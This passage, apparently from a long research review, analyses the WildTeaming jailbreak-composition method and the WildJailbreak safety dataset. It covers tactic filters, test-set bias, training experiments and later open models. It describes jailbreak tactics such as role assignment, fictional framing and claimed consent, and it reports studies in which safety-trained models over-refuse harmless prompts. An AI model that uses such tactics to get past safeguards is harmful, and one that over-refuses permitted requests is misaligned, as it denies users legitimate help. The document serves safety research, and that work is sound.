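| 4 | 80.5% | 165 | 9.94 |
| 5 | 78.0% | 160 | 11.43 |
| 6 | 79.0% | 162 | 10.16 |

Combining tactics increases the variety of attacks up to about four tactics, then the gain levels off. It did not increase the ordinary success rate, which is based on a single selected attack per request. That rate was 95.1% with one tactic and 92.7% with four, a difference of one request. Combining tactics might also have made attacks stronger against a better-defended target than Vicuna.

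Forty-one requests are too few to distinguish between settings with similar scores. Suppose the scores of individual requests have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible for scores between 0 and 1 that average about 0.8. The standard error of *D* is then 0.3/√41, or 4.7 percentage points, and the standard error of a difference between two settings is about 6.6 points if the settings are independent. The rise from one tactic to four is 15.1 points, more than twice that, so it is probably real. The differences among three, four, five and six tactics are at most 3.4 points and could easily be chance. Both settings in each comparison used the same requests, so comparing them request by request would be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't publish scores for individual requests.

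The same caution applies to the filters. The researchers tested them on attacks that each combined three sampled tactics with one fixed tactic.

| Filters | *D* | Distinct attacks counted (of 205) | Average tries to first success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.4% | 171 | 3.64 |
| Off-topic only | 83.9% | 172 | 2.95 |
| Harmfulness only | 85.9% | 176 | 2.62 |
| Both | 86.8% | 178 | 2.46 |

Both filters together added seven distinct attacks, and the off-topic filter alone added one. With the fixed tactic and both filters, going from three sampled tactics to four lowered *D* from 86.8% to 82.4%, and going to five raised it to 86.3%. The dip has no obvious cause, so it is probably noise, and it is larger than the whole effect of the filters. The chosen setting also worked well on HarmBench's 159 test requests, where *D* against Vicuna-7B was 88.1%. This supports the setting as a whole, but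 the researchers did not repeat the comparison without filters on those requests.

A more convincing benefit is that it takes about a third fewer tries before the first success. This means fewer wasted queries to the target, although the attacker model presumably has to produce extra rewrites to replace the rejected ones.

The main reason to filter training data is that a rewrite that has lost its harmful intent gets paired with the wrong response. These attack experiments don't measure that problem, because in an attack such a rewrite only wastes one of 30 tries. The paper's training experiments vary the amount and type of data but not the filtering, so they don't show how much a model gains from filtered data.

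### Tactics given and tactics used

WildTeaming records the tactics it gave the attacker model for each attack. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports that these tactics don't always appear in the attack, because the model sometimes leaves out those that don't suit the request. The labels therefore list the tactics supplied, and someone would have to read the attack to know which tactics it contains.

The paper doesn't report how often tactics go missing, but one of its counts suggests that many are lost or blended. In the tests on 41 requests, the successful attacks contained 30 different clusters of tactics when each attack used one random tactic, 38 with four, and 42 with six. Even one successful attack per request, with four tactics each, would involve 164 draws from a pool of thousands, which should give well over a hundred different tactics. The paper doesn't explain how it identified these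 clusters, and a coarser grouping than the one used for the pool could account for much of the gap. If it doesn't, the attacker model seems to turn very different instructions into a rather small set of familiar tactics.

These labels make it hard to tell which tactics work. Suppose that attacks containing a tactic succeed 60% of the time and attacks without it 40%. If the attacker model uses the tactic in only 70% of the attacks labeled with it, the labeled attacks succeed 54% of the time. If it also adds the tactic unprompted to 10% of the attacks without the label, those succeed 42% of the time. The measured difference is then 12 points instead of 20. If the attacker model skips a tactic mainly on certain topics, the comparison also mixes the effect of the tactic with the difficulty of the topic.

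The paper's breakdown of success by tactic has this problem, and the groups are also small. Attacks labeled with irrelevant details succeeded against Tulu2-7B 44.4% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those labeled with perverse rules. Those percentages fit 8 of 18 attacks and 20 of 27, too few to rank the tactics reliably.

The group sizes also suggest that tactics common in the logs were not much more likely to be sampled than rarer ones. The breakdown comes from a test set of 2,000 attacks, each composed with one to five tactics from the 500 most frequent clusters. With an average of three tactics per attack, each cluster would appear about 12 times if all were equally likely. The published percentages fit groups of roughly 11 to 33 attacks, even though the paper describes these tactics as top or representative ones.

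One remedy is to label the finished attacks. *The Art of the Jailbreak* does this with a fine-tuned model that identifies the tactics in a composed prompt. These labels describe the text itself, but they reintroduce the errors of extraction. In the paper's published example, the model lists forceful language, deceptive framing and a supplied opening sentence, but omits the request for a step-by-step explanation, which is one of WildTeaming's seed tactics. Running such a model over WildJailbreak and comparing its labels with the sampled tactics would give a rough estimate of how often the attacker model uses the tactics it is given. Having people check a few hundred of the disagreements would improve that estimate.

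## Turning synthetic attacks into a training set

WildJailbreak contains 261,534 queries, each paired with the response a model should learn to give. WildTeaming's harmful attacks make up less than a third of them. The rest are plain harmful requests and two kinds of harmless prompt, which the researchers added so a model would learn to refuse harmful requests without refusing everything that looks like a jailbreak.

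### Four kinds of query

| Kind of query | Pairs | Response |
|---|---:|---|
| Vanilla harmful | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Vanilla benign | 50,050 | Answer |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | The refusal written for the vanilla query |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | Answer |

The vanilla harmful queries, which make harmful requests directly, teach a model what to refuse. If the model were trained only on disguised harmful requests, it might learn to refuse prompts because of the disguise and still answer harmful requests made directly.

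The vanilla benign queries are harmless but contain alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects, such as one about how to exterminate household pests. Without them, a model could do well on the vanilla examples just by reacting to keywords.

Training on the adversarial harmful queries teaches the model to refuse a disguised request the same way it refuses a plain one. Without them, the dataset would cover only direct requests, leaving the gap that Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization.

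The adversarial benign queries use the same tactics for harmless ends. Without them, every assigned role or fictional setting in the safety data would be paired with a refusal, and the simplest thing for a model to learn would be to refuse any prompt that contains one. Many people write such prompts for ordinary reasons, such as writing a story. The researchers' experiments with parts of the training data removed mostly support this reasoning.

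### From a harmful request to its refusal

GPT-4 wrote the vanilla harmful queries, using five examples that the researchers had collected by hand for each category of risk. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* says there were 13 categories, but its appendix lists 12, in four groups: malicious uses, harmful language, misinformation and privacy. Cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, which are separate areas in HarmBench, have no categories of their own and presumably fall under illegal activities. The researchers then removed queries that shared too many word sequences with others and any that their classifier labeled harmless.

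GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals, with instructions to decline but otherwise be as helpful as possible, for example by warning the user and suggesting a lawful alternative. The refusals are therefore fairly long and often explain what is wrong with the request.

WildTeaming then used GPT-4 or Mixtral to turn these queries into attacks, applying two to seven tactics at a time. To vary the results, the program switched between the names and definitions within a cluster. After filtering, the researchers thinned out attacks with common openings, such as "Imagine" or "You are a". Finally, they paired each attack with the refusal that GPT-3.5 had written for the plain request.

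One published attack asks for a named woman's therapy records. It describes the task as memory research, claims that she has consented, gives the model the role of a medical AI and supplies a data-file template to fill in. GPT-3.5 wrote the accompanying refusal without seeing the claim of consent, so the refusal can't explain why that claim makes no difference. The woman also appears to be invented, so a model that complied would have to make the records up. The example teaches models to refuse this type of request, whether or not real information is at stake.

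Reusing refusals costs less than generating new ones, and it avoids showing the attacks to GPT-3.5, which might have complied. Three versions of GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to between 44% and 61% of the attacks in WildJailbreak's test set, although those attacks are harder than average.

There is also a case in principle for refusals that ignore a request's disguise. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. They argue that some alignment problems are better seen as inconsistency than as a failure to know the best response.

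The drawback is that the model isn't trained to discuss the disguise. Someone who really is a researcher, or really has consent, gets a refusal that doesn't mention it. If a rewrite has drifted from the original request, like the one asking for a script that does no permanent damage, the attached refusal also warns about something the user did not ask for. The responses are also less varied than the queries, because 132,778 harmful queries share at most 50,050 refusals.

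Fixed responses also become more outdated over time. Irpan and colleagues distinguish two causes. The developer's rules may change, or the responses may come from a model weaker than the one being trained. Both problems could affect WildJailbreak. In one of its published harmful queries, the user asks the model to diagnose their symptoms and say whether they have a psychotic disorder. Some developers would now want a careful answer to that question instead of a refusal.

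The evidence on training with weaker models' responses is mixed. In an experiment on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also wrote WildJailbreak's responses. Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after training on its own responses. The training responses were answers to reasoning questions, however, and short refusals may do less damage. In their jailbreak experiments, responses from the previous generation of models lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.6 points compared with fresh ones. WildJailbreak's benign half is probably the larger worry, because it contains 128,756 full answers from GPT-3.5 for a newer model to imitate.

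### Making harmless prompts look like attacks

GPT-4 also wrote the vanilla benign queries, and GPT-3.5 answered them. Some follow the ten categories in XSTest, such as figurative language, words with two meanings, and violence in a video game. Others discuss copyright, crime, sex, stereotypes or private information in a harmless way. Because the training data borrow XSTest's categories, a low refusal rate on XSTest is weaker evidence of how a model trained on WildJailbreak would treat other harmless prompts.

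To make the adversarial benign queries, the researchers ran these harmless queries through WildTeaming with the same tactics and two attacker models. A tactic can introduce harm that the original query lacked. For instance, an instruction to play a criminal might turn a question about locks into a request for help with a burglary. The researchers therefore used the harmfulness classifier in reverse, keeping only low-risk rewrites. They describe no off-topic filter for this part, but one is less necessary here because GPT-3.5 answered the rewritten prompt rather than the original query, so the response matches the prompt even if the topic has changed.

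As a result, the responses to harmless adversarial prompts can play along with a fictional setting or an assigned role, while the refusals of harmful ones never mention it. A model could learn from this to accept the setting when the request is harmless and ignore it otherwise, which is close to what most developers want. But GPT-3.5 may have refused some harmless prompts because they looked like jailbreaks. The paper describes no check for this, and any such refusals would teach the over-refusal that the harmless adversarial examples are meant to prevent.

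The benign queries also differ from the harmful ones in ways that have nothing to do with harm. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* lists the 25 most common three-word sequences in each part of the dataset. "How can I" appears 7,466 times in the vanilla benign queries. It is not on the list for the vanilla harmful queries, so it appears there at most 415 times, the count for the last entry. A model could therefore lower its training error by treating the phrase as a sign of safety.

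The adversarial parts are better matched, though not perfectly. The rates below are the published counts divided by the number of queries, and a few queries may contain a phrase more than once.

| Phrase | Per 100 harmful attacks | Per 100 harmless ones |
|---|---:|---:|
| "You are a" | 18.6 | 21.8 |
| "Imagine you are" | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| "I want you" | 11.0 | 4.4 |

The gap for "imagine you are" may come from thinning out common openings, a step the paper describes only for the harmful attacks. If so, a step meant to reduce repetition also made the phrase a weak sign that a prompt is harmless. Applying the same thinning to both parts would avoid this. A developer could also train a simple classifier to test how well short phrases alone separate harmful from harmless queries. The better the classifier did, the more a model trained on WildJailbreak could learn to rely on wording instead of what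 the user is asking for.

### The two test sets

The researchers built separate test sets of harmful and harmless attacks. For the harmful set, they started from HarmBench requests that do not appear in the training data and composed attacks with one to five tactics each. They also replaced common openings with synonyms, so that a model could not rely on the exact wording it had seen in training. Filtering left about 12,000 attacks. The researchers tried these on the weakest model from each family in their comparison, and the final set has 2,000 attacks that succeeded against at least one.

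This selection raises scores. Suppose that a share *q* of the 12,000 attacks beat at least one weak model, and that a target model gives harmful answers to a share *r* of all 12,000. If the 2,000 are a fair sample of the attacks that got through, then

ASR on the test set ≤ *r* / *q*

The two sides are equal if every attack that succeeds against the target also succeeds against a weak model. If the test set contains all the attacks that got through, *q* is 2,000/12,000, or one sixth, and the selection could have raised scores up to sixfold. A target that failed on 5% of the original attacks could then score 30%. If more than 2,000 attacks got through, *q* was higher and the effect smaller. In either case, the ASR does not estimate how often a new WildTeaming attack would succeed.

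The set can still be used to compare models, with some caution. Each weak model used in the selection gets the full increase, because every attack that succeeded against it stayed eligible. A more capable model benefits if some attacks work only on capable models, because the selection removed those attacks.

The models in the 2024 results differed widely. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 76.2% of the attacks, Vicuna-7B to 64.8%, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 to 37.4% and Llama-3-8B to 14.8%. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* attributes the gap to the better safety data that companies keep private. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 also had private data and its January 2024 version gave harmful answers to 61.2% of the attacks, about the same as Vicuna. The version from two months earlier had done so for 43.9%, so newer versions were not always safer.

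The benign test set is much smaller. At least three people judged each of its prompts harmless. The paper gives its size as 250 prompts in the main text but 210 in the appendix. The published refusal rates are all multiples of 0.4%, which is one prompt in 250, so the experiments probably used 250.

### Scores since 2024

Later researchers still treat the harmful test set as a challenge. *Self-ReSET* (2026), on training reasoning models to recover from unsafe lines of thought, uses 250 randomly chosen prompts from the WildJailbreak test set as one of its four jailbreak benchmarks. A sample of that size gives a fairly imprecise estimate. If a model's true ASR were 10%, the standard error would be 1.9 percentage points, so two models with that same ASR, measured on different samples, could differ by four or five points by chance.

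*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives eight pairs of scores on the harmful and benign sets, where higher appears to be better on both. Seven of the eight harmful-set scores lie between 12.6 and 71.7, so those models were far from saturating the test. A near-perfect score on the harmful set means little without the benign score, because a model can get one by refusing nearly everything. The eighth pair, 99.6 on the harmful set and only 5.7 on the benign set, suggests a model that did this.

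The strongest models of 2026 may well do better, judging by their scores on other fixed sets of attacks. In *aiXamine* (2026), a set of evaluations covering safety, security and privacy, Gemini 3 scored 94.9 out of 100 on a fixed collection of jailbreaks and Grok 4.1 scored 99.1. Against PAIR, which revises its attacks after each failure, they scored 20 and 38. Claude-4.5 and the Qwen3.5 models scored at least 96 on both tests. Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 may have scored lower against PAIR partly because it gets several tries at each request. Even so, a model could get a perfect score on WildJailbreak's fixed attacks and still fail against an attacker that adapts. Developers may also include public test prompts in their training data, deliberately or not, which would raise scores more than general robustness.

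Scores on the benign set are closer to the ceiling. Irpan and colleagues used 105 of its prompts to measure over-refusal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.1% of them before any additional training. All five models they tested started between 93% and 98%. The set is no longer very useful for comparing such models, but it can still show whether safety training makes them refuse more benign prompts.

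Consistency training did cause such damage. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash respond to plain harmful requests, then trained it to give the same refusals to disguised versions. Gemini's attack success rate on ClearHarm, a separate set of harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it then answered only 73.1% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one response over another, it answered 63.8%.

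With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for 73.1% runs from 64.4% to 81.7%, so the drop is real but its size is uncertain. Irpan and colleagues warn that the prompts do not represent what users ask, because all of them are designed to look harmful. A model that refuses a quarter of them might refuse very few ordinary requests. The measure also counts only refusals, so a useless answer scores as well as a good one. Irpan and colleagues included no harmless prompts in the jailbreak training, and they expect that adding some would reduce the over-refusal. WildJailbreak's benign half serves the same purpose.

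### Release and the risk of misuse

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released WildJailbreak in June 2024. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) announced it together with the WildTeaming code, two models trained on the data, and WildGuard, a tool for detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Ai2 wanted to let researchers outside the large companies study and improve safety training.

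The same data could help someone attack a model. WildTeaming's researchers acknowledge in their ethics statement that the attacks can draw out harmful responses. They planned to put the dataset behind a content warning and an agreement limiting access to researchers with a valid need for it. They argue that the benefit to safety research far outweighs the additional risk from releasing the data.

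The argument is plausible. The tactics come from logs that were already public, and the dataset pairs its harmful queries with refusals, not with the information requested. An attacker would mainly gain the convenience of tens of thousands of ready-made prompts.

Requiring an agreement to access the dataset makes casual misuse less convenient, but it would do little to stop someone with the skill to run the method. The paper prints dozens of example attacks and the instructions for the attacker model, which anyone can read without an agreement. With the public code and an open model such as Mixtral, a person denied the dataset could compose new attacks.

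## What training on the data changes

In 2024, WildTeaming fine-tuned a small open model on WildJailbreak. The tuned model refused far more harmful requests than the same model without that data, and answered nearly as many harmless ones. WildTeaming then removed parts of the data to see what each contributed. Training on the harmful attacks protected the model mainly against other attacks, and seems to have worked best when the data also included harmless prompts written in the same style. The experiments don't show whether it mattered that the tactics came from real users.

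### The main experiment

The researchers started with the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. To teach it general skills, they used Tulu2Mix, a collection of instructions and responses. Some of its responses open with a refusal and then comply, so the researchers removed every example that a keyword filter flagged as a refusal, leaving about 300,000. They added 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each kind, and trained the model on the combined set twice.

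*WILDTEAMING at Scale* compares this model with three others built on the same base. The first was trained on the original Tulu2Mix, including its refusals, and the second on the filtered version alone. The third was trained on the filtered version plus older public safety data: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the Safe-RLHF preference dataset, and the *Do Anything Now* collection of forum jailbreaks.

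| Training data | HarmBench ASR | "Do Anything Now" ASR | WildJailbreak test ASR | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MT-Bench score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original Tulu2Mix | 20.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% | 9.6% | 5.87 |
| Filtered Tulu2Mix | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 5.84 |
| Filtered, plus older safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 7.6% | 6.10 |
| Filtered, plus WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 6.29 |

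The HarmBench column covers 159 plainly worded requests. For the "Do Anything Now" column, the researchers put HarmBench requests into forum templates and sampled 300 of the results. MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 scores a model's answers out of 10.

The model complied with 5 of the 159 HarmBench requests when trained with WildJailbreak, compared with 94 when trained without it. On a larger set that adds copyright requests and requests with supporting context, its attack success rate (ASR) was 9.1%. Most of the remaining failures involved copyright, where the ASR was 20.0%, or cybercrime, where it was 17.3%. WildJailbreak has no separate category for cybercrime, which may partly explain the failures there, but it also has none for chemical and biological weapons, and the model complied with none of those requests.

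Over-refusal hardly changed. The model refused 22 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, and the other three refused between 19 and 24. Six of the nine general ability scores were lower than with the filtered mix alone, but none by more than 2.6 points. The rise on MT-Bench is probably noise, because the score moved between 5.86 and 6.29 with no clear trend as the researchers varied the amount of WildJailbreak data. A 13B model trained on the same data had similar safety results, with an ASR of 2.5% on HarmBench and 10.7% on "Do Anything Now".

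On HarmBench, the model trained on the older safety data did worse than the model trained with no safety data. Training on Safe-RLHF alone raised the attack success rate from 59.1% to 77.4%. The researchers suspect that the data's format is the cause. Safe-RLHF and Anthropic's dataset consist of pairs of responses with the better one labeled, and the better response can still be a bad one for a model to imitate.

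Other choices would have made a stronger baseline. Training on Anthropic's dataset alone gave an ASR of 45.3%, and training on Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, which the researchers left out of the combined set, gave 32.7%. However, the model trained on Safety-Tuned LLaMAs lost considerable general ability, and its score on grade-school math problems fell from 35.0% to 12.5%. None of the older datasets matched the original Tulu2Mix, whose ordinary refusals brought the ASR down to 20.8%.

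The "Do Anything Now" result is more impressive. The older safety data included prompts from the same forum collection as the test's templates, yet the model trained on that data had nearly twice the ASR of the WildJailbreak model. But WildJailbreak's tactic pool probably included some of the tactics in those templates too, because people had pasted popular forum templates into the chat logs.

### Removing parts of the data

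The researchers also trained models on selected parts of WildJailbreak, each time with the filtered Tulu2Mix.

| WildJailbreak data used | HarmBench ASR | "Do Anything Now" ASR | WildJailbreak test ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak test prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Vanilla only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
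| Vanilla harmful only | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

Training on vanilla data alone gave the lowest attack success rate on HarmBench, 3 of 159 requests. The large improvement on plain requests in the main experiment therefore doesn't depend on the mined tactics, since direct requests written by GPT-4 and answers written by GPT-3.5 were enough.

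Training on the tactics matters for disguised requests. A model trained only on vanilla data, which contains undisguised requests, still gave harmful answers to 57.5% of the attacks in the WildJailbreak test set and 43.7% of the "Do Anything Now" attacks. Its training data included at most 50,000 plain refusals, and these carried over poorly to disguised requests, which fits Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalization.

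More surprisingly, models trained only on adversarial data showed the reverse gap. They refused most disguised requests but complied with at least a fifth of the plain ones. The likely cause is the rest of their training data, Tulu2Mix. The researchers had filtered out its refusals, so nearly every plain request the models trained on came with an answer.

Training on harmful data alone caused severe over-refusal, but only on some kinds of prompts. The model refused 54.4% (136 of 250) of the harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak test set but only 10.0% of those in XSTest. XSTest's prompts are short questions with alarming words, whereas training had made the model more likely to refuse long prompts full of roles and scenarios. A developer who measured over-refusal with XSTest alone would have missed the problem.

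Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem when Irpan and colleagues trained it without harmless examples. In the 2024 experiment, adding harmless attacks to the training data cut over-refusal on the same kind of prompt to between 1.6% and 2.8%, while the ASR on the harmful test set stayed at 2.5% or below.

### What harmless attacks teach a model

Adding harmless attacks, which the model learns to answer, also made it better at refusing harmful ones, though this is harder to explain. A model trained only on harmful attacks had an ASR of 1.0% on the WildJailbreak test set and 44.3% on "Do Anything Now". When the researchers added harmless attacks, the ASR rose slightly on WildJailbreak, to 2.5%, but fell to 16.0% on "Do Anything Now".

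One explanation is that the model trained only on harmful attacks learned to refuse any prompt written in WildTeaming's style. The test attacks use the same 500 clusters of tactics as the training attacks, so they are worded similarly. Refusing by style therefore catches nearly all the harmful test attacks but also many harmless ones, which matches the 54.8% over-refusal. It fails on forum templates, which people wrote in a different style.

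When the training data includes harmless requests written like jailbreaks, the style is no longer a useful clue, because prompts that share it lead to both refusals and answers. The model has to rely more on the request itself, which stays the same when the disguise changes. A model that relies on the disguise can fail against a new one, and the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained only against GCG had a similar weakness.

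Another possible explanation is the amount of data, but the paper's smaller experiments make it unlikely. Adding the harmless attacks presumably doubled the adversarial data from 50,000 examples to 100,000, although the paper doesn't list the sizes of these reduced sets. In the smaller experiments, the ASR on "Do Anything Now" was 42.0% with only 2,000 adversarial examples, half of them harmless, and 26.3% with 10,000. About a thousand harmful attacks mixed with a thousand harmless ones thus did as well as some 50,000 harmful attacks alone. The comparison isn't exact, because the smaller experiments used half as much general data.

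The harmless examples also include many answers from GPT-3.5, and imitating a fairly cautious chatbot might make a model more cautious. The vanilla data allow a rough check. Adding harmless vanilla queries, also with GPT-3.5's answers, to the harmful vanilla ones lowered the ASR on "Do Anything Now" from 49.3% to 43.7%. This 5.6-point drop is much smaller than the 28.3-point drop from adding harmless attacks, so the style of the harmless prompts seems to matter more than the source of the answers.

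One result, from another outside test called JailbreakTrigger, doesn't fit the style explanation. The test has 400 prompts built with 13 kinds of attack. The model trained only on harmful attacks refused 80.5% of them, and the model also trained on harmless attacks refused 80.0%. If the harmless examples had taught the model to look past style in general, its score should have risen here too. JailbreakTrigger counts refusals rather than harmful answers, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the case for the style explanation depends heavily on one set of forum templates.

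A direct test would be to put harmless requests into "Do Anything Now" templates. If the model trained only on harmful attacks has learned WildTeaming's style, it should answer most of these requests, even though it refuses half of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. If it refuses about half of the templated requests too, it has learned to refuse jailbreak-style prompts more broadly, and its high ASR on the harmful versions would need another explanation.

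### How much data is enough

In another set of experiments, the researchers kept all 300,000 general examples and varied the amount of WildJailbreak data, with equal amounts from each of its four kinds.

| WildJailbreak examples | HarmBench ASR | "Do Anything Now" ASR | WildJailbreak test ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak test prompts refused |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
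| 20,000 | 6.9% | 22.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 40,000 | 6.3% | 21.7% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 80,000 | 4.4% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 120,000 | 3.8% | 25.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 160,000 | 5.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 200,000 | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The first 20,000 examples account for 93% of the total drop in ASR on HarmBench, 84% on "Do Anything Now" and 96% on the WildJailbreak test set. The other 180,000 lowered the HarmBench ASR by 3.8 points, or six requests. They also reduced the number of harmless prompts the model refused from 11 to 4.

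On "Do Anything Now", the ASR rose to 25.0% at 120,000 examples and then dropped to 14.0%. With 300 prompts, the standard error of each figure is between 2 and 2.5 points, so the 11-point drop is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. Random differences between training runs could explain it, but the paper reports only one model for each size and no error bars. The same uncertainty applies to the smaller differences in all three tables.

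When the researchers halved the general examples to 150,000, adding only 2,000 WildJailbreak examples cut the ASR from 69.2% to 6.9% on HarmBench, from 72.5% to 9.5% on the WildJailbreak test set, and from 74.7% to 33.7% on "Do Anything Now". With 40,000 WildJailbreak examples, the "Do Anything Now" figure was 12.3%, slightly lower than with 200,000 and the full general mix. The proportion of safety data may matter as well as the amount, or the difference may be more noise.

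The researchers conclude that a robust model needs far more than 2,000 examples. Their results support this for "Do Anything Now" and for over-refusal, which fell from 8.8% on the harmless attacks with 2,000 examples to 3.2% with 60,000. But for plain requests, the smallest amount of data they tried gave most of the benefit.

The kind of training example mattered much more than the number. In the same experiments, the attack success rate on the WildJailbreak test set was still 57.0% after training on 60,000 vanilla examples. Training on 2,000 mixed examples, only about 500 of which were harmful attacks, brought it down to 9.5%.

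Each training attack combines two to seven tactics, so 500 attacks would involve roughly 2,250 draws from the 500 tactic clusters. If every cluster were equally likely, all but about six would appear at least once. Even if a model needs only a few hundred attacks, then, it may still need many different tactics. To test the value of variety, the researchers would have had to keep the number of attacks fixed and reduce the number of clusters, for instance from 500 to 50.

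### What the comparison leaves open

The experiments show that WildJailbreak as a whole worked better than the older public data. When announcing the dataset, Dziri interpreted the results more broadly, as support for using varied real-world conversations to make models safer. But the researchers didn't train a model on an equal number of attacks built from invented tactics, so the experiments can't separate the effect of mining tactics from real chats from the effects of the dataset's size, its responses or its harmless half.

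Size is the least likely explanation of the three. Training on the 2,000 WildJailbreak examples gave an ASR of 6.9% on HarmBench, compared with 32.7% for the best older dataset. Response quality is a more likely explanation, at least for plain requests, where the improvement came from the vanilla data, which contains no tactics. For "Do Anything Now", the harmless attacks made the largest difference. They also contain mined tactics, but the style explanation requires only that harmful and harmless prompts look alike, so tactics invented by a language model might work just as well.

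The very low ASR on the WildJailbreak test set is weak evidence for mining, because the test and the training data use the same tactics. The researchers also used this test to compare training on WildJailbreak with two defenses that leave the model unchanged. Self-Reminders lowered the ASR from 71.0% to 41.9%, and SmoothLLM, which makes five altered copies of each prompt, lowered it to 42.2%. Training on WildJailbreak lowered it to 1.7%, but neither of the other defenses was adapted to these attacks.

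### Use in later open models

The best-documented uses of WildJailbreak are in later models from Ai2, which helped create the dataset. The reports on those models show how the data works in a full training process, but they aren't independent endorsements.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes models that Ai2 built on Llama 3.1. Of the 939,344 prompts Ai2 used in fine-tuning, 50,000 (5.3%) came from WildJailbreak. Ai2 first removed the 0.7% of WildJailbreak that overlapped with its safety tests. The report also lists 26,356 WildJailbreak prompts for preference tuning, but this figure may be a mistake because the report gives exactly the same number for two other datasets.

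When the developers left out all their safety data, the 8B model's average safety score after fine-tuning fell from 93.1 to 74.7. None of its other eleven scores changed by more than 1.9 points. The safety data therefore had little effect on general ability, as in the 2024 experiment. But the developers removed WildJailbreak together with 50,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, another Ai2 safety dataset, and about 11,000 from CoCoNot, which teaches models when not to comply. The result doesn't show how much WildJailbreak contributed.

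Some of the protection disappeared after fine-tuning, when the developers used direct preference optimization and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems. The table below compares the 70B model's accuracy with that of two competitors. The WildJailbreak test includes both harmful and harmless prompts.

| Model | "Do Anything Now" | WildJailbreak test |
|---|---:|---:|
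| Tulu 3 70B after fine-tuning | 93.7 | 88.6 |
| Tulu 3 70B after preference tuning | 69.0 | 86.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B, final | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 80.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 93.3 | 66.0 |

Preference tuning caused most of the loss on "Do Anything Now". The developers had GPT-4o rate the responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not safety. Since a jailbreak is a set of instructions, a response that obeys it could score well on instruction-following. The 8B model's score fell in the same way, from 88.3 to 69.7 and then 62.0. Its score on XSTest rose from 90.4 to 93.3 over the same stages, so the later training may have traded some robustness for better judgment on ordinary prompts.

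The comparison with the competitors resembles the contrast in the 2024 experiment. Tulu 3 70B beat Qwen by 20 points on the test that shares its tactics with WildJailbreak, but lost by nearly 26 on the forum templates in "Do Anything Now". Training on the same style of attack probably explains much of Tulu's lead on the first test. The competitors may have had a similar advantage on the second, because the forum prompts had been public since 2023 and their developers could have trained on them.

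According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 followed the Tulu 3 recipe for OLMo 2, with small changes to the preference data and the reinforcement learning. This implies that OLMo 2's fine-tuning used about as much WildJailbreak data as Tulu 3's.

Olmo 3 Think is a later family of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Olmo 3* lists 41,100 WildJailbreak prompts in the fine-tuning data for the 7B model and 40,002 for the 32B model. That is close to the number in Tulu 3, but only 1.8% of a much larger total. The developers generated new reasoning and responses for the prompts they collected, so WildJailbreak served mainly as a source of prompts, which avoids the problem of GPT-3.5's aging answers.

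After fine-tuning, the 7B model had an average safety score of 65.8. Two other open reasoning models of the same size, OpenThinker3 and OpenReasoning Nemotron, scored 31.6 and 30.3. This suggests that reasoning training alone doesn't make a model safe, although the models differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the safety data. Qwen 3 8B scored 68.3, so Olmo 3's data gave it no clear advantage over a strong model with a private training recipe.

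Unlike Tulu 3, the Olmo 3 models became safer in later training. The 7B model's score rose to 70.7, and the 32B model's score rose from 64.8 to 68.8. When the developers extended the 32B model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, its score rose to 83.6. Both versions used the same fine-tuning data, so the extra 14.8 points came from the longer reinforcement learning.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) trains a reasoning model on safety data that the model writes itself. It steers the model toward refusing harmful requests, then filters the responses with a safety classifier before training. The researchers got nearly the same safety scores for Qwen3-4B with two different classifiers, and they attribute the method's success to the steering. If a model can write its own refusals this well, the variety and realism of the attacks in a dataset such as WildJailbreak matter more than the responses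 that came with them.

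## Mined tactics compared with tactics invented by models

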